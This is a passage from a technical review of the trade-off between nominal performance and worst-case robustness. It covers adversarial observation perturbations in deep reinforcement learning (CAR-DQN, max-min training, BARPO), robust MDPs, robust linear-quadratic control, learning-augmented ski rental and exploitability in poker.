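The formula compares the estimate at the false reading with a target computed from the true state, because the agent cannot restart the game from a reading that the adversary invented. If rewards and transitions change smoothly, the gap between the two is at most proportional to ε, but near a cliff edge it can be large. Suppose an action is worth 100 on one side of the edge and 0 on the other, and the adversary's budget allows it to produce the same reading from either side. Any estimate for that reading will then miss at least one of the targets by 50 or more, and training would blur the difference in value that the policy needs to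 tell the two sides apart.

The experiments on four Atari games include several variants that help identify which part of the method matters. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lower of the scores under two attacks with a budget of 1/255.

| Error minimised in training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 21 / −21 | 33.9 / 0 | 1,326 / 0 | 43,795 / 0 |
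| 2-norm (average of squared errors) | 21 / −21 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,315 / 19 | 30,620 / 0 |
| Worst nearby reading, plain average over the batch | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,314 | 40,890 / 36,740 |
| Worst nearby reading, λ = 1 | 21 / 21 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,050 |
| Worst nearby reading, largest error in the batch only | 21 / 21 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,284 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

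Li and colleagues cite the contrast between the 1-norm, the 2-norm and CAR-DQN as evidence that robustness needs the infinity-norm. The third row supports a narrower conclusion, that searching for the worst nearby reading provides most of the robustness, even when training averages the results over the batch. Giving extra weight to the largest errors helps mainly in RoadRunner. Using only the largest error in each batch roughly halves the score in that game, which they attribute to discarding the rest of the batch.

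Finding the exact worst permitted screen is infeasible, so the search is approximate. A gradient search can miss the worst screen and underestimate the error. Interval bounds, which track the range of values each part of the network can take, never underestimate the error but may overestimate it. A RoadRunner policy trained with gradient search scored 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under the stronger attack. None of its actions had a certificate, but interval bounds gave certificates for most frames.

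During CAR-DQN training, the scores with and without an attack rose almost together in all four games, over five random starting points. That is what one would expect if the two goals coincide at this budget, but the evidence covers only one family of algorithms on games with a handful of actions. In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly. For these methods, the relevant error is a difference between probability distributions, and they again argue that ordinary training controls its average over states while robustness requires controlling its maximum. They applied the resulting method, CAR-PPO, to simulated robots.

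### Ordinary and max-min training

If average error were the whole problem, training directly for worst-case return should solve it. Write V(π) for the clean return of policy π and V(π, ν) for its return under adversary ν. Ordinary training and max-min training pursue

ordinary: max over π of V(π)

max-min: max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν)

When the adversary cannot change the best action, the same policy solves both problems. But PPO and similar methods search only locally, adjusting the network's parameters in small steps in the direction that raises the objective fastest. They stop making progress at a stationary policy, where the objective has zero slope and does not curve upwards. At the edge of the permitted range, such as a probability of 0, a policy is also stationary if every permitted small change would lower the objective. A stationary policy may be the best overall or only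 better than its neighbours.

Li and colleagues prove that max-min training approaches a stationary policy, up to an error that depends on how closely the training adversary approximates the strongest one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the adversary's problem has a simple bowl shape near each state, which they concede may not hold for neural networks. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem does not show how high the return is when training stops.

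### A two-state trap

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a task small enough to calculate. An agent is in either a bad state or a good one and can push or coast. (These names are for convenience; the paper numbers the states and actions.)

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being in the good state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Push | −0.45 | 30% |
| Bad | Coast | −0.10 | 1% |
| Good | Push | 0.50 | 80% |
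| Good | Coast | 0.50 | 1% |

The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary may report either state at any time. The best policy is to push in both states, so false readings don't lower its return. These are the returns of the four deterministic policies, averaged over the two starting states.

| Policy | Clean return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Coast in both states | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Coast in the bad state, push in the good state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
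| Push in the bad state, coast in the good state | −2.09 | −2.09 |
| Push in both states | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Ordinary training improves the policy easily when it starts from coasting in both states. The agent first learns to push in the good state, which steadily raises its return from −0.65 to 0.22. Once it pushes there more than about 78 per cent of the time, pushing in the bad state also raises the return, because the agent now stays in the good state long enough to make up for the reward lost by pushing in the bad one. The return then rises to 1.03.

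Against the strongest adversary, the policy halfway along this route does as badly as any. The adversary swaps the readings, so the agent pushes in the bad state and coasts in the good one. To avoid this, a policy has to push with the same probability x whatever it reads. Its return starts at −0.65 when x = 0, falls to −0.94 at x = 0.34, recovers to −0.65 only at x = 0.63, and reaches 1.03 at x = 1.

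Max-min training first evens out the two probabilities, because the adversary can exploit any difference between them. If they meet below 0.34, every small increase lowers the return, so training moves the policy back to coasting in both states. That policy is perfectly robust in that no false reading lowers its return, but it earns little. Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies end there.

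The paper describes the same obstacle geometrically. The policies that the adversary cannot hurt form two regions that touch at a single point, where the agent pushes 78 per cent of the time in both states. Above that point, the only such policies are those that ignore the reading. Below it, they cover a wide area that includes pushing in the bad state and coasting in the good one, because no false reading can make that policy worse. Removing the shared point would separate the regions, and the paper concludes that max-min training tends to have more isolated stopping points than ordinary training. In this example, however, the barrier is the dip at x = 0.34 rather than the narrow connection, since the worst-case return rises all the way from the dip through the shared point to x = 1.

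The example explains only half of the pattern. In it, ordinary training finds the policy that is best for both average performance and robustness, whatever the starting point. It doesn't explain why training so often finds fragile policies in larger tasks, though the rare large errors described above may.

### Four simulated robots

Li and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots with both objectives, using PPO as the base algorithm. They also tested BARPO, which replaces the strongest adversary with a milder one. Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the lowest return under the same six attacks as before.

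| Robot | Ordinary | Max-min | Milder adversary only | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Max-min training lowered the clean return by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 on Walker2d, 72 on HalfCheetah and 68 on Ant, while raising the lowest attacked return on all four. BARPO (last column) did better than max-min training on both measures for every robot, so the max-min policies were well below the trade-off frontier, at least as measured by these six attacks. The drops in clean return therefore overstate how much average performance must be given up for robustness on these tasks.

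One of the max-min results also looks wrong because the policy scored higher under attack than without it. On Hopper, it averaged 2,101 with true readings and 3,156 under the critic-based attack. An agent could compute the same disturbance and apply it to its own readings, so a policy with a clean return about 50 per cent higher was easy to construct, but training did not produce it.

The clearest sign of failed training comes from Humanoid, a harder robot whose observations contain 348 numbers. The ordinary policy had a return of 5,227 without an attack and 910 under the strongest of four attacks. The max-min policy did worse on both measures, with 551 and 522. Training with the milder adversary alone gave 6,177 and 5,871. The two learned attacks, which were often the most damaging on the other robots, were not run on Humanoid.

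### A milder adversary

BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation) has two levels. At the lower level, an adversary chooses the reading that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. At the upper level, training maximises the policy's return under that adversary. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π(a | ŝ)]

which is zero when the policy treats the true reading s and the false reading ŝ alike and grows as its responses diverge. This adversary has the same aim as the MAD attack. It ignores reward, so it does at most as much harm as the strongest adversary and sometimes helps the agent.

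In the two-state task, the adversary swaps the readings whenever the policy treats them differently. An agent that starts by coasting in both states now sees "bad" when it is in the good state, so it learns to push on that reading, and its training return rises from −0.65 to 0.22. Then it learns to push on the other reading too, and the return rises to 1.03. It no longer dips along the way because the adversary swaps the readings consistently instead of picking the most harmful combination at each point. However, only the final policy is safe, since a policy from partway through training would still score −2.09 against the strongest adversary.

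Li and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem about adversaries that lower the return by small gradient steps. If such an adversary changes the action probabilities slightly, the harm it does is at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence. The theorem links large changes of action to harm for this type of attack, but it does not show that the largest change does the most harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary only approximates the strongest one.

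In practice, BARPO minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus κ times the loss under the milder adversary. The "Milder adversary only" column in the robot table shows results without the ordinary term. Compared with max-min training, using only the milder adversary raised the clean return by 75 per cent on Hopper, 105 per cent on Walker2d, 156 per cent on HalfCheetah and 113 per cent on Ant. It also raised the lowest attacked return by 173 per cent on Walker2d, 209 per cent on HalfCheetah and 61 per cent on Ant. On Hopper, the lowest attacked return rose by only 36 points, which is too little to support much of a conclusion.

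Adding the ordinary term to max-min training also restored the clean return, to slightly above BARPO's on three of the robots. But it helped robustness much less, and BARPO's lowest return under attack was still 193 per cent higher on HalfCheetah and 138 per cent higher on Ant. The choice of adversary therefore matters even when the policy is no longer stuck at a low clean return.

These comparisons support the claim that max-min training misses better policies, but they don't establish that the shape of the landscape is the reason. The max-min adversary in the experiments is an approximation. It looks for a false reading that makes the recorded action less likely if that action seemed better than average, or more likely if it seemed worse, based on a noisy estimate from sampled episodes. The KL adversary needs only the policy's own probabilities, which are known exactly, so some of BARPO's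 advantage may come from a more reliable training signal. The two methods also used different search procedures for the disturbance. The paper's pictures of peaks and valleys are schematic or come from the small example, and nobody has mapped the surface for the robots in comparable detail.

The returns measured under attack are only upper limits on worst-case return, and the six attacks include only methods available when the paper appeared. All the policies are small networks that control simulated bodies, and most took about two hours to train on an ordinary processor. The results might differ for larger policies or for tasks in which a disturbance can hide the best action.

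Even with BARPO, the weight κ moves the policy between the two goals.

| κ | HalfCheetah: clean / lowest attacked | Ant: clean / lowest attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The policies with κ = 0.1 beat ordinary PPO on both measures, so on these figures ordinary training was also below the frontier. Among the BARPO policies, every gain in attacked return came with a loss of clean return. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased attacked return by about 2,400 points and reduced clean return by about 300. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 added only about 250 points under attack and reduced clean return by about 1,000. The remaining trade-off could come from the robots' tasks or from the training method, and such experiments cannot separate the two without a known frontier to compare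 against.

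## Exact trade-off curves in planning and control

In some decision problems simpler than robot control, researchers can calculate the trade-off frontier or prove limits on it, which shows how much loss is unavoidable. These problems include planning with uncertain rewards, linear control under disturbances, and acting on a prediction that may be wrong. Most of the examples measure performance as a cost, so lower is better. The price of robustness is then how much more cost a robust policy incurs than the best ordinary policy when nothing goes wrong.

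### Planning with uncertain rewards

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a planner who knows how actions change the state but knows the rewards only roughly. For each state, the planner has a best guess of the rewards, called nominal, and a set of other values they might take. A policy π has a nominal return P(π), calculated from the best guesses, and a worst-case return R(π), calculated from the least favourable rewards in the sets. For every weight λ from 0 to 1, Xu and Mannor maximise

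λP(π) + (1 − λ)R(π)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary planning, and with λ = 0 only the worst case counts.

Xu and Mannor prove that every policy on the frontier is optimal for some λ. This means the frontier has no dents, since no value of λ would select a policy inside one. To see why, let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The possible values of x form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, finitely many corners and no dents. The nominal return is the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in x. The worst-case return is the minimum of many linear sums, one for each possible set of rewards, so it is concave in x. The frontier therefore can't have a dent, because mixing the x values of two policies gives a policy whose nominal and worst-case returns are at least the same weighted average of theirs.

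Suppose a decision has two actions. Action A has a nominal return of 10 and a worst-case return of 0, while action B has a nominal return of 8 and a worst-case return of 5. Weighting the nominal return by λ and the worst-case return by 1 − λ gives 10λ for A and 5 + 3λ for B, so A is better when λ is above 5/7 and B is better when it is below. The frontier consists of A, B and every lottery between them, all of which tie at λ = 5/7.

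Parametric linear programming does this for larger problems. It starts with the best policy for λ = 0, calculates the value of λ at which a neighbouring corner of the polytope becomes better, moves to that corner, and repeats until λ = 1. Because there are finitely many corners, this produces the whole frontier without trying every λ. The number of moves can grow exponentially in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice. If several policies tie for the best worst case, the method starts from the one with the highest nominal return. This rules out policies like the one in Grand-Clément's example, which had the best possible worst case but earned less than it could have in other cases.

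Xu and Mannor applied the method to a machine that wears out. At each step the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, in which case it may move to the next level of wear. The nominal running cost rises roughly with the square root of the wear level, while the uncertainty about that cost rises in proportion to the wear level.

| λ | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
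|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal cost only) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| 0 (worst case only) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full protection raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, a change of about 12 per cent in each. On average, each extra unit of nominal cost reduces the worst-case cost by 1.8 units. Because the frontier is convex, this reduction starts above 1.8 and falls below it as protection increases. At the policy for λ = 0.5, a further unit of nominal cost would reduce the worst-case cost by at most one unit. The paper doesn't describe the policies, but the robust ones probably replace the machine earlier, because a worn machine has the most uncertain running cost.

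Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times with running costs drawn at random from their ranges. Policies with λ close to 1 had the lowest average costs but did worse on measures that heavily penalise expensive runs. The nominal costs in this test were the true averages, so even a planner with an accurate model may prefer a robust policy if expensive runs matter enough.

### Uncertain transitions and the need for memory

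Errors in the rewards do not change which states a policy visits, so the same x gives both the nominal and the worst-case return. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, a policy's x differs between the nominal and worst cases. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the best action then depends on how the agent reached its current state. Here is their example, with roads in place of numbered states.

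A dispatcher sends a driver north or south with equal probability. The north road normally leads to a delivery worth 10, but if it is closed, a diversion takes the driver to a junction. The south road always leads to the same junction. From there, the main road leads to a delivery worth 5. The short cut normally leads to a delivery worth 8, but if it is closed, the driver gets one worth 4. The north road and the short cut are both open in the nominal world and both closed in the worst case.

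| Choice at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always the short cut | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Main road if coming from the north, short cut if coming from the south | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Short cut if coming from the north, main road if coming from the south | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 |

With λ = 0.5, the best policy is the one with the highest sum of nominal and worst-case returns. A driver who arrives from the north knows that the north road is closed and the nominal model is wrong. Her choice affects only the worst-case return, so she should take the main road. A driver who arrives from the south has learned nothing, and the short cut adds 3 to her nominal return and takes 1 from her worst-case return.

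A driver who forgets where she came from can toss a coin at the junction. Her worst-case return is still 4.5, but her nominal return is only 8.25. Remembering the route therefore raises the nominal return by 0.75 without lowering the worst-case return. Policies that depend on history are hard to compute, because 20 steps with two possible outcomes each produce about a million histories. Xu and Mannor conclude that finding the best trade-off is generally intractable when transitions are uncertain.

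### The price of robustness in linear control

Linear control has infinitely many states, but its equations are simple enough to solve. The state x is a list of quantities such as position and velocity, and it changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ + δₜ

where u is the control, w is random noise, δ is a push chosen by an adversary, and the matrices A and B describe the system. The cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the control, so it penalises both distance from the target and effort. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, define three long-run average costs.

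- The nominal cost includes random noise but no adversary.
- The robust cost includes no noise, and the adversary chooses the worst pushes whose average squared size is at most ε.
- The adversarial cost includes both.

The standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the nominal cost, and an H∞ ("H-infinity") controller minimises the robust cost. To find the controller that minimises the adversarial cost, Lee and colleagues replace the adversary's budget with a penalty of γ² per unit of squared push. (This γ is not the discount factor.) If γ is very large, pushing is never worthwhile for the adversary, and the best controller is the LQG controller. As γ falls, the adversary pushes harder and the best controller becomes more cautious. Below a critical value, the adversary's gain is unlimited against every controller. Lee and colleagues then search for the γ at which the adversary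 uses exactly its budget ε.

The trade-off can be worked out by hand for a system with one position and one control. Let xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ + δₜ, where wₜ is noise with variance 1 and the pushes δₜ have an average square of 1. The cost per step is x² + u². The controller sets u = −kx, so a larger gain k means a stronger correction. Its nominal cost is (1 + k²)/(2k − k²) and its robust cost is (1 + k²)/k².

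| Gain k | Charge γ that makes this gain optimal | Nominal cost | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | Infinite | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.7 | 2.50 | 1.64 | 3.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 1.41 (the critical value) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The worst-case adversary pushes by 1 in the same direction at every step, which holds the state at 1/k. Random pushes of the same size partly cancel out, much like random changes to the 900 weak cues.

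Raising the gain from 0.618 to 0.7 lowers the robust cost by 16 per cent and raises the nominal cost by only 1 per cent. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers the robust cost by about 10 per cent and raises the nominal cost by 9 per cent. The first step raises the nominal cost so little because the nominal cost is at its minimum at 0.618, where its curve is flat. A small increase in the gain from that point raises the nominal cost in proportion to the square of the increase, but lowers the robust cost in proportion to the increase itself.

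For large γ, the change in the gain is roughly proportional to 1/γ², so the price is proportional to 1/γ⁴. In the example, halving γ from 10 to 5 raises the price from about 0.00006 to 0.001, or about sixteenfold. Lee and colleagues prove that the same power of γ applies to systems with many state variables when the controller sees the whole state. If γ is large enough,

c₁σ²η²/γ⁴ ≤ price ≤ c₂σ²/(νγ⁴)

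where σ² is the variance of the noise, and c₁ and c₂ depend on other properties of the system.

The quantity ν measures controllability, which is how far a given control effort can move the state in the direction that is hardest to reach. η measures how far disturbances can move the state in the direction that is easiest to disturb while the ordinary controller is running. Robustness therefore reduces average performance only a little when the controls can quickly correct any error, and a lot when disturbances can easily drive the system in some direction.

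Lee and colleagues tested this on a system with a position and a velocity. The control changes the velocity, and the position changes by ρ times the velocity at each step. When ρ is small, the controller has little influence over the position. Over two steps, ν is 0.011 for ρ = 0.15 and 0.38 for ρ = 1. The gap in cost between the ordinary and robust controllers shrank steadily as ρ rose over this range. A similar result holds for estimating the state from sensors, where observability (how well the readings determine the state) takes the place of controllability. When controllability and observability were both poor, the trade-off was worse than when only one was.

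The bounds are better at identifying systems that lose a lot of average performance to robustness than at predicting the size of the loss. In a one-dimensional estimation problem, the upper bound was several orders of magnitude above the true loss, although the lower bound followed it closely. The proofs cover controllers designed for a given penalty γ, but Lee and colleagues only conjecture that the loss depends on the same properties when the designer fixes the budget ε instead.

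*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the trade-off in a larger system, a simulated Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the ordinary controller did best and the adversarially robust one came close. The robust controller did best when the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, and also against the worst-case adversary.

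### When the model is slightly wrong

These curves assume that the equations describe the real system exactly. A stability margin measures how far the system can depart from its model before the controlled state grows without limit. A controller that sees the whole state and minimises average quadratic cost has a guaranteed margin, so the system stays stable even if the controls have only a little more than half their modelled effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that controllers that also minimise average quadratic cost, but must estimate the state from noisy sensors, have no guaranteed margin.

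Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one control and one sensor. When the weight on errors and the assumed noise are both 1, the system becomes unstable if the controls are about 6 per cent stronger than the model assumes. If both are 100, less than 1 per cent is enough. The controller is still optimal on average for the modelled system, but its errors grow without limit on an almost identical system.

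Lee and colleagues ran a related experiment with a pole balanced on a cart. A camera tracks a single point on the pole, and its reading combines the cart's position with the pole's tilt. A lower point gives less information about the tilt. In the linear model, lowering the point worsened the trade-off between nominal and adversarial cost.

They then tested the controllers on the full nonlinear equations, with only slight random noise and no adversary. The robust controller still had a much lower cost than the LQG controller at all three camera points tested, and its advantage grew as the point moved down the pole. A controller from an established method that combines the nominal and robust goals did about as well as the robust one.

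This doesn't contradict the optimality of LQG, which holds only for the linear model. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the error from approximating the pole's nonlinear motion with linear equations. The model also divides continuous time into steps of 0.04, which may have contributed. A robust controller can therefore have a higher nominal cost than LQG in the model but a lower one in the system it controls.

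### Acting on a learned prediction

In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how many days the season will last. With perfect foresight, she would pay the smaller of b and the number of days. The competitive ratio is her actual cost divided by this amount. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice the minimum.

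*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, gives the skier a machine-learned prediction of the season's length. If she trusts it completely, she buys on the first day if the predicted length is at least b and otherwise never buys. This is optimal when the prediction is right. But if the prediction is wrongly short, she may keep renting indefinitely, and the ratio has no upper limit.

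Their rule uses a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. (This λ is unrelated to Xu and Mannor's weight.) The skier buys on day λb if the prediction is at least b, and on day b/λ otherwise. Ignoring rounding, there are four cases.

1. The rule correctly expects a long season. The skier pays λb in rent and b for the skis, while the minimum is b, so the ratio is 1 + λ.
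2. The rule wrongly expects a long season. At worst, the season ends on the day she buys. She has paid (1 + λ)b when λb would have been enough, so the ratio is 1 + 1/λ.
3. The rule correctly expects a short season. She only rents, and the ratio is 1.
4. The rule wrongly expects a short season. At worst, the season lasts until day b/λ. She pays b/λ + b when b would have been enough, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

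The table gives the purchase days for b = 100. The last column is for a rule that picks the purchase day at random and has the same worst-case limit.

| λ | Purchase day if the prediction is long | Purchase day if the prediction is short | Limit if the prediction is right | Limit however wrong it is | Limit if right, randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.22 |
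| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 improves the first limit by 0.5 and worsens the second by 1. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 improves the first by only 0.4 and worsens the second by 8. The randomised rule does better because no single season length is bad for every possible purchase day. Its limits apply to the expected cost, provided nobody can set the season's length after seeing which day the skier drew. The figures in the last column hold for large b.

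Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that no fixed rule can improve on both limits. Suppose the prediction is a very long season, b is 100, and the skier insists on a ratio of at most 1.5 if the prediction is right. She must buy by day 51. If she buys on day 51 and the season ends that day, she has paid 150 instead of 51, a ratio of 2.94, which approaches the limit of 3 as b grows. Buying earlier makes the ratio even higher. Wei and Zhang also prove that the randomised rule is essentially the best possible for large b. Their proof describes a rule by its probability of buying on each day, which makes both limits linear constraints. The frontier then comes from a linear program, as in Xu and Mannor's problem.

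Real predictions usually fall between perfect and arbitrarily wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the prediction is off by η days and the minimum cost is OPT, the ratio is also at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT). With λ = 0.5 and OPT = 100, this limit is below 2 for errors of less than 25 days. In simulations with b = 100, seasons lasted 1 to 400 days and prediction errors were normally distributed. The fixed rule with λ = 0.5 had a lower average ratio than the best randomised rule without predictions, even when the standard deviation of the errors was as high as 200 days. However, the fixed rule's worst-case limit is 3, while the randomised rule's is about 1.58.

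Even a rule with the best pair of limits can do worse than necessary for particular predictions. With λ = 0.1, a skier who expects a short season waits until day 1,000 to buy. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) has her buy on day 100 instead. The ratio is still 1 if the prediction is right, but the worst case falls from about 11 to 1.99. If the prediction is 105 days, she should wait until day 106. The ratio is then at most 1.05 if the prediction is right and 2.05 if it is wrong, compared with 1.09 and 10.9 under the original rule. For predictions of very long seasons, no rule can improve on the original pair of limits.

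The same conflict appears in other problems. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves the limits 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ for a problem in which a network appears gradually and an algorithm must choose points so that every link touches a chosen point. In a star-shaped network, choosing the centre is like buying skis, and choosing the outer points one by one is like renting. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies predictions that assign a probability to each season length. If a rule's extra cost is at most of order √b when these probabilities are right, it must be at least of order b log b when they are badly wrong.

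A proven limit for one algorithm can greatly overstate how severe the trade-off is. Kumar and colleagues also studied how to schedule jobs of unknown length on a processor to minimise the sum of their finishing times. For two jobs, if this total may exceed the minimum by 10 per cent when predictions are correct, their method is proven to keep it within 8 times the minimum in the worst case. Wei and Zhang found a method that lowers this limit to 1.625 and proved that no method can do better. The figure of 8 comes largely from a loose proof, since any schedule that keeps the processor busy gives a total of at most twice the minimum for two jobs.

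### Which results apply to neural policies

The lower limits for ski rental apply to every decision rule, including a neural network of any size. On day 50, a season that is about to end looks the same as one that will last all winter, and the prediction is the same for both. The trade-off arises because the skier must decide whether to make an irreversible purchase before she can check the prediction. If the shop refunded unused skis, relying on the prediction would cost her little. The lamp game has a similar limit, because the policy must act on a reading that fits two different situations.

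Xu and Mannor's frontier has no dents, and the same is true for learned policies if designers can choose a policy at random before each episode. A suitable random choice then beats any policy inside a dent, as in the coin toss between the close line and the wide line. A set of single trained networks can still have dents, and a weighted training objective would then miss some useful policies.

The first step towards robustness lowers the average return only slightly if two further conditions hold. The return must change smoothly with the policy, and the starting policy must already be the best on average. BARPO's results on HalfCheetah followed a similar curve as κ rose. But a trained network is rarely the best possible policy, so it may gain some robustness without losing any average return. Near a cliff edge, however, a small change in the policy can have a large effect on the return.

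The exact calculations do not carry over to neural policies. Parametric linear programming needs a list of all states, and dividing each of Hopper's 11 observed numbers into ten ranges would give 100 billion states. In linear control, a simple formula gives the strongest adversary, but researchers can only search for the strongest attack on a neural policy. A curve measured by training networks with different weights on average performance and robustness is therefore only an estimate of the frontier.

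Many algorithms for training neural policies use regularisation, a penalty that discourages a policy from concentrating on a single action. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst case within some set of possible rewards. Suppose two actions have nominal rewards of 1 and 0.9, and an adversary can change this pair of rewards by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. Always taking the better action guarantees 0.5, while choosing between them with equal probability guarantees about 0.6, because the adversary has to split the change between both rewards. Ordinary regularisation of the policy does not protect against uncertain transitions, because that requires a further penalty that depends on the values of the states.

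## Opponents that exploit a policy's habits

Small games also have exact trade-off curves. Here the adversary is the other player, who lowers the policy's return through legal moves rather than by falsifying readings. Most games in this literature are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. No strategy earns more against this opponent, so paper is the best response. But an opponent who notices the habit can switch to scissors and win every game. Playing all three moves with equal probability earns 0 on average, whatever the opponent does.

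A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that much. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as the gap between the value v and the worst payoff that an opponent τ can force:

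ex(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

Here u is the expected payoff. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so uniform play has an exploitability of 0 and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. A policy's worst-case return is the game's value minus the policy's exploitability. The gain against the expected opponent takes the place of clean return.

A player could toss a weighted coin before each game to decide between paper and uniform play, but other mixtures do better.

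| Exploitability | Best mixture: rock, paper, scissors | Gain from best mixture | Gain from coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 | 1/6, 5/6, 0 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best mixtures first replace scissors with paper, because scissors loses to an opponent who favours rock. They keep rock because it breaks even against this opponent and beats the scissors that a hostile opponent would play against paper. Each extra 0.1 of exploitability adds 0.05 to the gain until exploitability reaches 1/3. Beyond that, the mixtures contain no scissors, so paper has to replace rock, and each extra 0.1 adds only 0.0125.

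### Limited exploitation in poker

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, but deviating from it often earns much more against a weak opponent, as Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, point out. Johanson and colleagues measured this trade-off in a two-player form of Texas Hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes. Their method, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows a known model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever does the most harm. It maximises

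p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × min over τ of u(σ, τ)

This is the same weighted sum that Xu and Mannor used, with the modelled opponent in place of the nominal rewards. Maximizing it gives an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. For any p above 0, no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model, since such a strategy would have a higher weighted sum. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the resulting strategy is uniform for p below 2/3, two-thirds paper and one-third rock for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and all paper for p above 8/9.

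The poker game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so Johanson and colleagues merged similar hands to get a game with about 6 billion. They modelled seven poker programs and computed a best response and a restricted response to each, choosing p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100. Exploitability and winnings are measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The table shows results for four of the programs. Each cell gives the winnings against the modelled program, then the average winnings against seven others, including a near-equilibrium program.

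| Modelled program | Best response | Restricted response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 / −63 | 234 / 32 | 123 / 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |

The best response to A60 lost to every other program, by as much as 701, while no restricted response lost more than 45 to any opponent. But the restricted responses earned less than the near-equilibrium program against opponents they were not designed for. This is not visible in the paper's averages, which include the modelled opponent. With A60 included, the restricted response to A60 averages 78 and the near-equilibrium program averages 56.

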